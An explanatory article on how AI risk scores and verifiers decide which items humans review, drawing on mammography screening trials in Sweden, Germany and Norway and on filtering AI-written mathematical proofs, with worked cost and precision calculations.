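European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about 2,300 second readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists to do these readings.

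The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether a score could show where the second reading is needed. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, which worked as follows:

1. A commercial program, Transpara 1.7.0, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its settings aimed to put about a tenth of all examinations at each score.
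2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist. Those with a score of 10 went to two, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
3. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10 they could also display marks on suspicious areas, after first reading the images without them.
4. A radiologist cleared the woman, called her back for further tests, or referred a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. The instructions were to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

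If the program failed to score an examination, two radiologists read it as usual. The trial tested a cutoff inside the review band, separating examinations read by one radiologist from those read by two. It did not test automatic submission or discarding, because the AI never cleared an image or called a woman back by itself.

The same reasoning applies to that cutoff. Suppose second readings find one more cancer for every ten detected. Among women with a score of 10, about 72 in 1,000 had a detected cancer, so finding one more would take around 140 second readings. Among women with lower scores, the rate was 1 in 1,000, so it would take around 10,000.

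### What the three analyses found

The trial's results were published in three stages. Lång and colleagues checked safety after the first 80,000 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported cancer detection for all women in the trial, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the papers report them.

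| Analysis | Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lång and colleagues | Women | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| | Cancers detected | 244 | 203 |
| | Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.1 (5.4–6.9) | 5.1 (4.4–5.8) |
| | False positive rate | 1.5% (1.4–1.7) | 1.5% (1.4–1.7) |
| | Readings | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Hernström and colleagues | Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| | Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
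| | Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |
| | False positives | 772, or 1.5% (1.4–1.6) | 765, or 1.4% (1.3–1.6) |
| | Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Gommers and colleagues | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| | Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| | Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |

The safety analysis could have halted the trial if detection had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Detection was instead about 20% higher than with double reading, though chance could still explain the difference (p = 0.052). In the full trial the increase was 29% (confidence interval 9% to 51%). The rate of false positives, women called back who did not have cancer, was nearly the same with and without AI support (ratio 1.01, 0.91–1.11). Precision, the share of women called back who had cancer, was 30.5% with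 AI support (27.8–33.3) and 25.5% without it (22.9–28.3).

Radiologists did 44.3% fewer readings in the first analysis and 44.2% fewer in the second, counting consensus meetings. Nearly all of the reduction comes from dropping the second reading for the large majority of women, so it depends little on the size of the top band. The program's settings aimed for about a tenth of examinations to score 10, but only 7.2% did. If a full tenth had scored 10, the reduction would still have been about 43%. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but at 50 examinations an hour, the readings avoided in the first analysis would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months.

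Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome, because a method that missed more cancers would leave more to appear later. The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its goal because the upper limit was below 1.20, the largest ratio it had set as acceptable. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the result does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

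The difference in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, is also hard to interpret. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, for totals of about 420 and 355 when added to the detected cancers. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have similar numbers of cancers. Some of the extra 65 may be due to chance, and others were probably cancers that would otherwise have come to light at the next screening or later. Some might never have caused harm. Detecting those is overdiagnosis, but it raises the measured sensitivity as much as useful detections do.

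The types of cancer found give some reassurance on this point. Hernström and colleagues found 58 more small invasive tumours (up to 20 mm) in the AI group, and no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. However, none of the three analyses included overdiagnosis or breast cancer deaths as an outcome, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses.

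The trial tested triage, visible scores and marks on the images together. Fewer readings alone are unlikely to find more cancers, so the increase probably comes from the scores and marks, and an operator who copied only the triage might not get the same increase. The radiologists, most of them experienced, did all the reading at one centre, using one make of mammography machine and one AI program.

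### What each score band contained

Lång and colleagues also broke down the first analysis by score.

| Score | Women | Cancers detected | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10, outside the top 1% of risk | 2,385 | 72 | 33 |
| 10, in the top 1% of risk | 490 | 136 | 4 |

The risk is far from proportional to the score, rising about twentyfold from the first row to the second and almost sixtyfold from the second to the last. The program's scores are closer to percentiles than to probabilities, so the cutoffs have to be based on counts like these.

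The first row helps in judging whether anyone needs to read the low-scoring images. Under the cost formula, ignoring the harm of unnecessary tests, a reading is worthwhile if the benefit of finding a cancer is more than about 5,000 times the cost of a reading. At 50 examinations an hour, 5,000 readings take roughly 100 hours of a radiologist's time for each cancer found. A screening programme might reasonably choose either to read these images or to leave them unread.

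The six cancers include only those the radiologist found. Only one radiologist read most of these images, so the count can't show how many cancers were missed. Radiologists also used information that the image score doesn't include. They called back 440 women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 of them because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A system that cleared low scores automatically would need another way to act on symptoms.

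### Normal labels and alerts in Germany

A larger German study, PRAIM, kept two readers and used AI to change what they saw. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The program, Vara MG, divided examinations into three groups:

- It labelled the least suspicious ones "normal" in the radiologist's list. These made up 56.7% of the total.
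- It raised an alert on the most suspicious 1.5%, but only if the radiologist had already judged the examination unsuspicious. The radiologist then looked at the marked region and either kept or changed the verdict.
- It gave no label to the rest.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists with AI support detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% (5.7–30.8) more than the 5.7 detected by radiologists without it. Those with AI support called back 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3 for those without it, a difference of −2.5% (−6.5 to +1.7).

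The adjustment matters because the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, and they used it more often for examinations labelled normal. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 against 6.0 in the group without AI, and 44.5 women called back per 1,000 against 38.4. The conclusion that AI support did not increase callbacks therefore depends on the statistical model. Eisemann and colleagues tested the model in several ways. In one test, they analysed a placebo intervention that should show no effect, and they found none (0.8%, with an interval of −9.9% to 11.6%).

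The alerts give more direct evidence. In the AI group, radiologists saw an alert on 2,233 examinations they had been about to clear. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. A second reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway, so the alerts probably added fewer than 204 diagnoses.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal. Radiologists had found 20 cancers among the 154,891 of these examinations in the AI group, or one in about 7,700. Without those 20 cancers, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group (4.9–29.9), and the number of women called back would have been 15.0% lower (11.2–18.6). Skipping these examinations would have removed more than half of all reading, but the calculation can't include cancers that both radiologists missed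 in examinations labelled normal.

### Removing the lowest scores from reading

Interval cancers show some of what such a calculation leaves out. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, ran Transpara 1.7.0 on old Norwegian mammograms and compared the scores with what happened to the women. Two radiologists had independently read each examination. Removing scores of 1 to 5 from their workload would have had these effects:

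| Group | Share with scores 1–5 |
|---|---|
| All examinations | 54% |
| False positives | 38.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers | 1.6% (15 of 949) |
| Interval cancers | 24.3% (74 of 305) |

If no radiologist had read the low-scoring images, the 15 screen-detected cancers would have been missed. The outcome would have been no worse for the women with the 74 interval cancers, because the radiologists had not detected those either. But leaving the images unread would prevent later improvements in reading from finding such cancers. A low score is also weaker evidence of health than one would infer from the 1.6%, because the program missed many of the same cancers as the radiologists. Some of these may not have been visible on the image.

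Koch and colleagues deliberately included many cancers, which made up 9% of their sample. The table's shares for each type of cancer are still meaningful, but the chance that a removed examination belongs to a woman with cancer is much too high. A later Norwegian study without this enrichment, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), gives a better estimate of that chance. It used the same version of the model to score 117,709 examinations. Its counts for scores of 1 to 5 add up to 49% of examinations, 17 of 737 screen-detected cancers (2.3%) and 39 of 200 interval cancers (19.5%). About one in 1,000 removed examinations was from a woman with either kind of cancer.

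Official guidance has so far not endorsed leaving images unread by a person. According to Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026), in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, Italy's national guideline now suggests using AI to decide whether one or two people read each mammogram from women at average risk without symptoms. The MASAI trial tested this design.

### When the same score changes its meaning

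A cutoff can become outdated without anyone changing it. Larsen and colleagues scored the same Norwegian examinations with Transpara 1.7 and its successor, 2.1. The last three rows of the table show totals of their counts for low scores.

| Group | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations with score 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers with score 10 | 87.1% | 93.5% |
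| Interval cancers with score 10 | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| False positives with score 10 | 25.2% | 31.4% |
| All examinations with scores 1–5 | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| Screen-detected cancers with scores 1–5 | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Interval cancers with scores 1–5 | 19.5% | 17.5% |

The update was an improvement. Under the MASAI rule, the new version would have sent 642 more examinations to a second reader, and 47 more of the screen-detected cancers would have had two readers. But it also changed what a score means. A programme that had decided against leaving scores of 1 to 5 unread because 17 cancers would be missed would have to reconsider, since with the new version four would be missed. But the new version also gave the highest score, 10, to 189 more of the women whom radiologists had called back unnecessarily, and radiologists who see a 10 may find it harder to clear such women.

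Individual scores can also change while the totals stay stable. The share of interval cancers with a score of 10 barely changed, but 23 of them rose to 10 and 24 fell below it. Among the screen-detected cancers, 58 rose to 10 and 11 fell below it. Under the MASAI rule, those 11 would have had one reader instead of two, although both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion in three of them.

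The meaning of a score can also vary between places. The same version gave a score of 10 to 7.2% of examinations in the Swedish trial and 10.1% in this Norwegian sample. The two programmes used different makes of mammography machine and screened women of different ages, and either difference could explain the gap. A cutoff from a published trial may therefore not produce bands of the same size or risk elsewhere.

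A screening programme can correct for this by keeping a set of cases with known outcomes, running every new version of the AI on it before use, and resetting the cutoffs. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms for this purpose, and say that any programme using AI also needs to monitor the AI's performance continuously. An operator whose verifier is a language model can do the same by re-scoring a fixed set of labelled candidates whenever the model or the prompt changes.

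### When reviewers rely on the score

The cost formula treats the reviewer's judgment as separate from the score, but a reviewer who sees the score may adopt it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen, using illustrative examples rather than measurements. In automation bias, a busy radiologist sees that the AI has marked nothing and signs the report without looking closely, so a small tumour goes unnoticed. In anchoring, a radiologist notices a suspicious outline but dismisses it because the AI gave the area a low score.

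Sánchez reviews the experimental evidence and reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made wrong suggestions or missed a cancer. In one trial, wrong advice misled even physicians trained in how AI works. This evidence comes from small, non-randomised or single studies, so the size of the effect in daily practice is uncertain.

In the worked example, a reliable reviewer raises the value of a candidate with q = 0.90 from 50 to 80. A reviewer who approves every high-scoring candidate lowers it to 40, because the operator pays for a review that catches no errors. The operator would be better off submitting the candidate unread, and would then know that nobody had checked it.

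In MASAI, Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores, expecting them to become less inclined to call back low-risk women and more alert with high-risk ones. They saw no sign of harmful automation bias, since the false positive rate did not rise. Readers didn't follow the highest scores blindly, as they called back only 39% of the women in the top 1% of risk. But a stable false positive rate is evidence only about excessive trust in high scores. Excessive trust in low scores would lead to missed cancers. The interval cancer rate is better evidence of those, and it was no worse than with double reading. Lång and colleagues also warn that over-reliance could grow once radiologists come to see the AI as safe.

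The German data allow a rough check on low scores, because the program also labelled examinations in the control group, where radiologists could not see the label. Among examinations labelled normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. The label may have made radiologists in the AI group less attentive, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations, compared with 30 on unlabelled ones. However, the rates are based on 20 and 25 cancers, radiologists chose when to use the AI, and easy images take less time anyway. The AI group also called back slightly more women with a normal label (12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8), whereas inattention would have lowered that rate.

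Both studies limited the AI's influence by controlling when radiologists saw its findings. Swedish radiologists read the images before turning on the AI's marks, and the German alert appeared only after the radiologist had reached a verdict. An operator can also hide the score from reviewers in a random sample of cases. If reviewers approve more wrong candidates when they can see a high score, the difference measures their over-reliance, and the operator should set the cutoffs using error rates from the cases with visible scores.

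### Escalating a language model's judgments

Language-model judges can use the same kind of routing. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) describes a system that predicts which of two AI answers people would prefer. An inexpensive model judges each pair first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the system passes the pair to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the system abstains and leaves the pair for a person to judge.

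The system estimates confidence by having the model imitate several human annotators, using examples of people's past choices, and measuring how often the imitations agree. The operator chooses a target, such as 80% agreement with people, and an acceptable risk that the threshold is wrong. The system then uses pairs that people have already judged to pick a confidence threshold. Except with the chosen probability, the model's accepted judgments will reach the target on new pairs of the same kind. This is the same reasoning used to certify precision, applied to the judge's verdicts.

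Jung and colleagues tested the system on part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between two models' answers. When GPT-4 had to judge every pair, it almost never reached 80% agreement with those choices. The system judged almost 80% of the pairs and agreed with people on more than 80% of those it judged, even though it used much cheaper models for some of the judging. For every 1,000 pairs, people would have to judge a little over 200, and up to about 160 of the automatic verdicts could still differ from a person's choice.

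The guarantee covers average agreement over all accepted pairs, so agreement could be much lower on a particular subject. The agreement is with people's preferences, and people don't always prefer the correct answer. Like the mammography cutoffs, the threshold is valid only for the models and the kind of cases that the operator used to set it.

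## Choosing which AI proofs experts should read

Sending every case in a score band to human reviewers doesn't limit how many they receive, and in research mathematics that can be far more than the available experts have time to read. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

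The rest depend on human readers. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered only seven relevant and found only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae reports that outside experts found the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that its own audit found it.

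### Reading the top k

If experts can check only k proofs, the simplest plan is to have a verifier rank all the candidates and give the experts the top k. Precision at k is the share of these k proofs that are valid, and recall at k is the share of all valid proofs in the pool that the experts receive.

Suppose a group of experts can check three proofs a month. In March the model works on fairly easy problems, and in April on harder ones. The table shows the verifier's score for each proof and whether the proof is valid.

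| Rank | March score | March proof | April score | April proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | valid | 0.83 | invalid |
| 2 | 0.92 | valid | 0.65 | valid |
| 3 | 0.88 | invalid | 0.61 | invalid |
| 4 | 0.81 | valid | 0.48 | invalid |
| 5 | 0.74 | valid | 0.42 | invalid |
| 6 | 0.55 | invalid | 0.30 | invalid |

The next table compares reading the top three with reading every proof that scores at least 0.70.

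| Month | Rule | Proofs read | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Top three | 3 | 67% | 50% |
| March | Score of 0.70 or more | 5 | 80% | 100% |
| April | Top three | 3 | 33% | 100% |
| April | Score of 0.70 or more | 1 | 0% | 0% |

In March, five proofs pass the threshold, but the experts have time to read only three. In April, the experts have time to spare, but the month's only valid proof goes unread because it scored below the threshold. Top-k review keeps the workload constant, but the score a proof needs to be read rises and falls with the quality of the pool.

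Both measures have limits that even a perfect ranking can't exceed. March had four valid proofs, so experts who read three proofs could find at most 75% of the valid ones. April had one, so precision at three could be at most 33%. A low figure may therefore be due to how many valid proofs the pool contains or how many proofs the experts can read, rather than to the verifier.

The experts read all k proofs, so precision at k is easy to measure. Recall is much harder to measure because someone also has to find out how many valid proofs are in the rest of the pool.

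### Aletheia and the 700 Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is an AI agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language. In December 2025, its developers ran it on 700 problems listed as open on Thomas Bloom's Erdős problems website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to the answers.

| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
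|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | – |
| Answer passed the AI verifier | 212 | 30% |
| People could grade the answer | 200 | 94% |
| Answer was technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Answer addressed the intended question | 13 | 21% |

The 12 answers excluded at the grading stage were too ambiguous to mark as right or wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask.

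The verifier filtered the answers, and people then screened what remained in two rounds. Nobody fixed the number of readings in advance, so this was not strict top-k review. Most of the first-round graders were not experts on the problems, and they passed 27 candidates on to experts. This can save experts a lot of time. If one expert reading counts as five first-round readings, screening 212 answers and passing on 27 takes the equivalent of 347 first-round readings. Sending all 212 straight to experts would take the equivalent of 1,060.

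The verifier's precision depends on what counts as correct. It was 31.5% for technically correct answers, or about three gradings per success, and 6.5% for answers to the intended question, or about 15 gradings per success. Only five of the 13 answers to the intended question appeared to be new, and the literature already contained solutions to the other eight problems. For new results alone, precision was 2.5%, or 40 gradings per success.

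The graders also had to decide which faults to forgive. For problem 652, Aletheia's argument was sound, but it stated a theorem with the wrong exponents and cited a source in which Feng and colleagues could not find it. They substituted the correct theorem and counted the problem as solved. For problem 1040, they kept a correct answer to one of its two questions and left out an incorrect answer to the other. A stricter standard would have given a lower precision for the same answers.

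### Why the recall is unknown

Nobody graded the 488 answers that the verifier rejected. If 1% of them were valid answers to the intended question, the verifier missed about five and its recall was 72%. If 5% were valid, it missed about 24 and its recall was 35%. The published counts are consistent with either rate, and they don't show whether the first-round graders wrongly dismissed any good answers.

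Grading a random sample of the rejected answers would narrow the range only slowly. If people graded 60 of the 488 and found none valid, as many as 22 of the rest could still be valid at 95% confidence, and recall could be as low as 37%. If they graded 150 and found none valid, as many as eight of the rest could still be valid, and recall could be as low as 62%. Grading 150 would take almost as much work as grading the accepted answers and would probably yield few new results, which helps explain why studies of this kind seldom report recall.

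The OpenAI release raises the same difficulty. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Scientific American* that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve. That list would help outsiders estimate how often the model succeeds, but they would also need the rejected proofs to measure recall.

### What one valid proof costs in reviews

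When an expert will read every accepted proof, the verifier's two kinds of error have different consequences. Accepting an invalid proof wastes an expert's time. Rejecting a valid one may lose a discovery, because nobody will look at it again. Nie and colleagues therefore propose one-sided verification, which aims to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while keeping the loss of valid ones below a set limit. They use two rates:

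- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid proofs that the verifier rejects. It equals one minus the false positive rate.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of valid proofs that the verifier rejects. It equals one minus recall.

The operator chooses a tolerance for the FNR, such as 5%, and looks for the verifier and threshold with the highest TNR within it.

The cost in expert time is the number of reviews per valid proof, which is one divided by precision. If p is the share of candidates that are valid, putting 1 − FNR for recall and 1 − TNR for the false positive rate in the precision formula gives

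reviews per valid proof = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

The 1 is the review of the valid proof, and the fraction is the number of invalid proofs that experts read along the way.

If p = 0.05 and FNR = 5%, then (1 − p) and (1 − FNR) are both 0.95 and cancel, so the number of reviews per valid proof is 1 + 20(1 − TNR). Nie and colleagues measured the TNR of three methods on Putnam100, a set of solutions to problems from a university mathematics competition. All three used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. A vote among 16 judgments of the whole solution had a TNR of 38.4%. Their own method, OSVerify, reached 70.4%, or 89.6% after further training. The table shows the resulting reviews per valid proof for three values of p.

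| Verifier | TNR | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Vote of 16 judgments | 38.4% | 65 | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 32 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| OSVerify with training | 89.6% | 12 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

The values of p are assumptions, and the workload depends heavily on them. Nearly half of the Putnam100 solutions are valid, so the test set can't show how rare valid proofs will be in research. An operator has to estimate p from earlier reviews on similar problems.

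The formula also shows why the FNR needs a limit. With a verifier that rejects 99% of invalid proofs and half of the valid ones, experts would need only 1.4 reviews per valid proof found at p = 0.05, fewer than with any method in the table. But they would never see half of the valid proofs, and they could not tell this from the number of reviews per valid proof.

Even a good filter may leave more proofs than experts can read. Of 1,000 candidates with p = 0.05, the vote would pass about 633, OSVerify 329 and the trained version 146. A group with time to read only 100 proofs would still have to rank those that passed.

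### Proposing errors, then checking them

OSVerify rests on the idea that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one. A human referee often works in the same two steps, first becoming suspicious of a line and then checking whether it really fails. The method works as follows:

1. A language model splits the proof into two consecutive parts, then splits each of those in two, unless a part is already too small to divide. Together with the whole proof, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
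2. For each piece, the model receives the problem and the full proof and lists specific errors in that piece, with a reason why each would invalidate the proof.
3. After merging identical errors, the system has a model judge each one 16 times as not real, minor or substantial.
4. The proof's rejection score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one error received. The system rejects the proof if this score reaches the threshold.

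The system uses the highest share because one fatal error is enough to invalidate a proof. But each additional proposed error is another chance for a convincing false alarm about a valid proof. With gpt-oss-120b and a requirement that no valid proofs be rejected, the untrained version could not reject any solutions on Putnam100. At least one valid solution always had the maximum rejection score, so any threshold that rejected other solutions would have rejected it too.

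Training made the judging step much better at dismissing such false alarms. Nie and colleagues collected 1,687 proposed errors, 784 of them substantial, and rewarded the model when its verdict matched the label. After training, the TNR on Putnam100 rose from zero to 85.8% with no valid solution lost.

More votes on whole proofs did not have this effect. Going from 16 judgments to 64 changed the vote's TNR on Putnam100 from 41.4% to 39.7%, because extra votes only estimate the model's usual judgment more precisely. When each method could use about 128,000 tokens per solution, the vote reached 41.4%, OSVerify 86.2% and the trained version 94.8%. The advantage therefore doesn't come from more computation, though these figures use the best settings Nie and colleagues found for each method on the test set.

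They also tested the underlying idea on research-level proofs. Judgments of whole proofs had an AUC of 0.68, and judgments of specific proposed errors had an AUC of 0.90. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because people labelled the whole proofs, while another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the proposed errors.

### The three test sets

Nie and colleagues used weak models as verifiers on purpose, to imitate problems that are beyond the verifier's own ability. They tested them on three sets:

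- Putnam100 has 50 valid and 58 invalid solutions. The valid ones are official solutions, and AI models wrote the invalid ones.
- Hard2Verify has 37 valid and 163 invalid solutions, all by AI models, to 79 difficult problems.
- FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid and 59 invalid solutions to 20 problems that mathematicians took from their own research. People wrote 17 of the solutions, and most of the others came from AI systems.

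The table gives each set's TNR at an FNR of at most 5%, followed by the number of reviews per valid proof if p = 0.05 and the FNR is exactly 5%.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 16 judgments | 38.4% (13.3) | 69.2% (7.2) | 35.9% (13.8) |
| OSVerify | 70.4% (6.9) | 84.7% (4.1) | 58.0% (9.4) |
| OSVerify with training | 89.6% (3.1) | 83.2% (4.4) | 62.3% (8.5) |

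On FirstProof-Eval, the set closest to research, the trained version still passes more than a third of the invalid proofs. The large gain on Putnam100 may partly reflect differences in writing, because a verifier could do well on that set by recognising the polished style of official solutions. That would not help it choose between two AI proofs. The training data also included other Putnam problems but none from First Proof.

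The sets are also small. An FNR of at most 5% allows two lost solutions on Putnam100 and only one on each of the others, so a single unusual solution can change the threshold and therefore the TNR. When Nie and colleagues resampled the model's judgments, the untrained version's TNR on Putnam100 had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

### Choosing the threshold on valid proofs

For these comparisons, Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they used to measure the TNR. An operator has to choose a threshold before knowing which new proofs are valid, so the researchers also tested thresholds set using 100 valid Putnam solutions to problems outside the test set.

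They sorted the 100 solutions by rejection score, from lowest to highest. For a target FNR of 5%, the rule was to reject only proofs that scored above the 99th. The 95th may seem the natural choice, but in a sample of 100 it could easily lie too low by chance. Consider the score that exactly 5% of all valid proofs would exceed. The 99th score in the sample lies below it only if at least 99 of the 100 solutions do, which has probability

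0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 = 3.7%.

For the 98th score, the probability is 11.8%, above the 10% risk that Nie and colleagues accepted. The next table shows how the thresholds performed on Putnam100. The last column again assumes p = 0.05.

| Target FNR | Method | Valid solutions rejected | Invalid solutions rejected | Reviews per valid proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Vote | 0 of 50 | 0 of 58 | 20 |
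| 5% | OSVerify | 2 of 50 | 45 of 58 | 5.4 |
| 10% | Vote | 1 of 50 | 17 of 58 | 14.7 |
| 10% | OSVerify | 3 of 50 | 47 of 58 | 4.8 |

At the 5% target, the vote rejected no proofs. At least two of the 100 valid solutions had all 16 votes for rejection, so a proof would have needed more than 16 to be rejected. Only someone who already knew the labels could have obtained the 38.4% in the earlier tables. OSVerify kept most of its advantage.

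This procedure needs no invalid proofs, and it doesn't depend on p. If the model produces many more bad proofs, the verifier still rejects the same share of valid ones, although the experts' workload grows. At this level of risk, a target of 5% requires at least 45 valid examples, and 1% requires at least 230.

The valid proofs used to set the threshold have to resemble the ones the system will receive later. A threshold set on official competition solutions, which are short and carefully written, could reject valid research proofs by an AI model far more often than the target allows, because those proofs may be long and clumsy.

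If experts can read only k proofs, an operator can combine the two rules by using such a threshold to discard proofs and then giving experts the k highest-ranked of the rest. The threshold limits the loss from discarding. The operator should save the unread proofs that passed the threshold so that experts can read them in a later month with fewer good candidates.

### Claims about research papers

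Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify with stronger models on current research. They say that it found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they examined, that OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes, and that human experts confirmed them. They also say that it helped an AI system prove three open conjectures in the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures that connects number theory with other fields. They report that 12 rounds of review by other AI models had missed a mistake that OSVerify found in a draft proof of another long-standing conjecture, about the Manin constant in number theory.

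*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives a similar account and adds another case, an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer. OSVerify caught a major error in the first draft. ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the repaired version and found nothing, but OSVerify then caught another major error in it. Liu co-authored the OSVerify paper and worked on the Langlands and Manin proofs, so these notes are not independent confirmation. Neither source names the experts who confirmed the errors in the OpenAI preprints.

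These cases concern finding errors, which is only part of what a filter has to do. The main conclusions of all 11 preprints survived revision. Rejecting all 11 was right if "valid" means free of nontrivial mistakes, but it would have discarded 11 good results if "valid" means that the main result is true and the proof repairable. Strict reports help an author who wants corrections before publication under either definition, but someone deciding which papers to leave unread has to choose a definition first.

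### Known results and misread questions

A verifier's score rates the written argument and doesn't show whether the result is new. Feng and colleagues found that searching the literature was the hardest part of their evaluation. A week after first publishing their study, they reclassified problem 935 from a new solution to an independent rediscovery.

Other groups have made the same mistake more publicly. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had only found solutions in existing papers. "Open" on Bloom's site means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. Liu mentions problem 397, which an AI model proved in January 2026. The problem had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

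A search may turn up an earlier proof, but finding none doesn't quite show that a result is new. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) says only that nobody has found an earlier solution to that problem, and mentions a contributor with a strong record of finding such solutions. AI can help with the search, as GPT-5 did when it found papers that Bloom had missed.

Deciding what a question means can take just as much expertise. Problem 728 was vague as listed, and Erdős's intention was unclear. For problem 75, Aletheia gave a correct answer to the question on the website, which Bloom had copied accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Feng and colleagues learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated the problem there. By then they had also spent time on a stronger version that another model had solved. They found essentially the same proof as that model's in a 1982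 paper and struggled to tell from the logs whether the model had rediscovered it or reproduced it from its training data.

Formal proof checkers don't establish whether a proof is faithful to the intended problem or whether it is original. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, therefore treats both as needing separate evidence.

Doing the checks in a good order can reduce the work. In the Aletheia study, graders found 50 proofs that were technically correct but answered the wrong question. If the misreadings were visible in how the answers restated the problems, checking the restatements first would have avoided up to 50 full proof checks. When a problem is obscure, a literature search is also worth doing before a long proof check.

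The number of reviews is only a rough measure of effort, because some proofs take much longer to read than others. A valid proof can also be lost if its intended reader gives up on it, as well as if the verifier rejects it. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a senior colleague tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). He said he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor.

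### When the reviewers are wrong

Expert labels also contain mistakes. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify and found that five of the 42 solutions its expert annotators had marked as valid were invalid. One cited a theorem that doesn't exist. Another, about a rectangle divided into smaller ones, assumed that every dividing line runs all the way across, which is false when a wide rectangle sits above two narrow ones.

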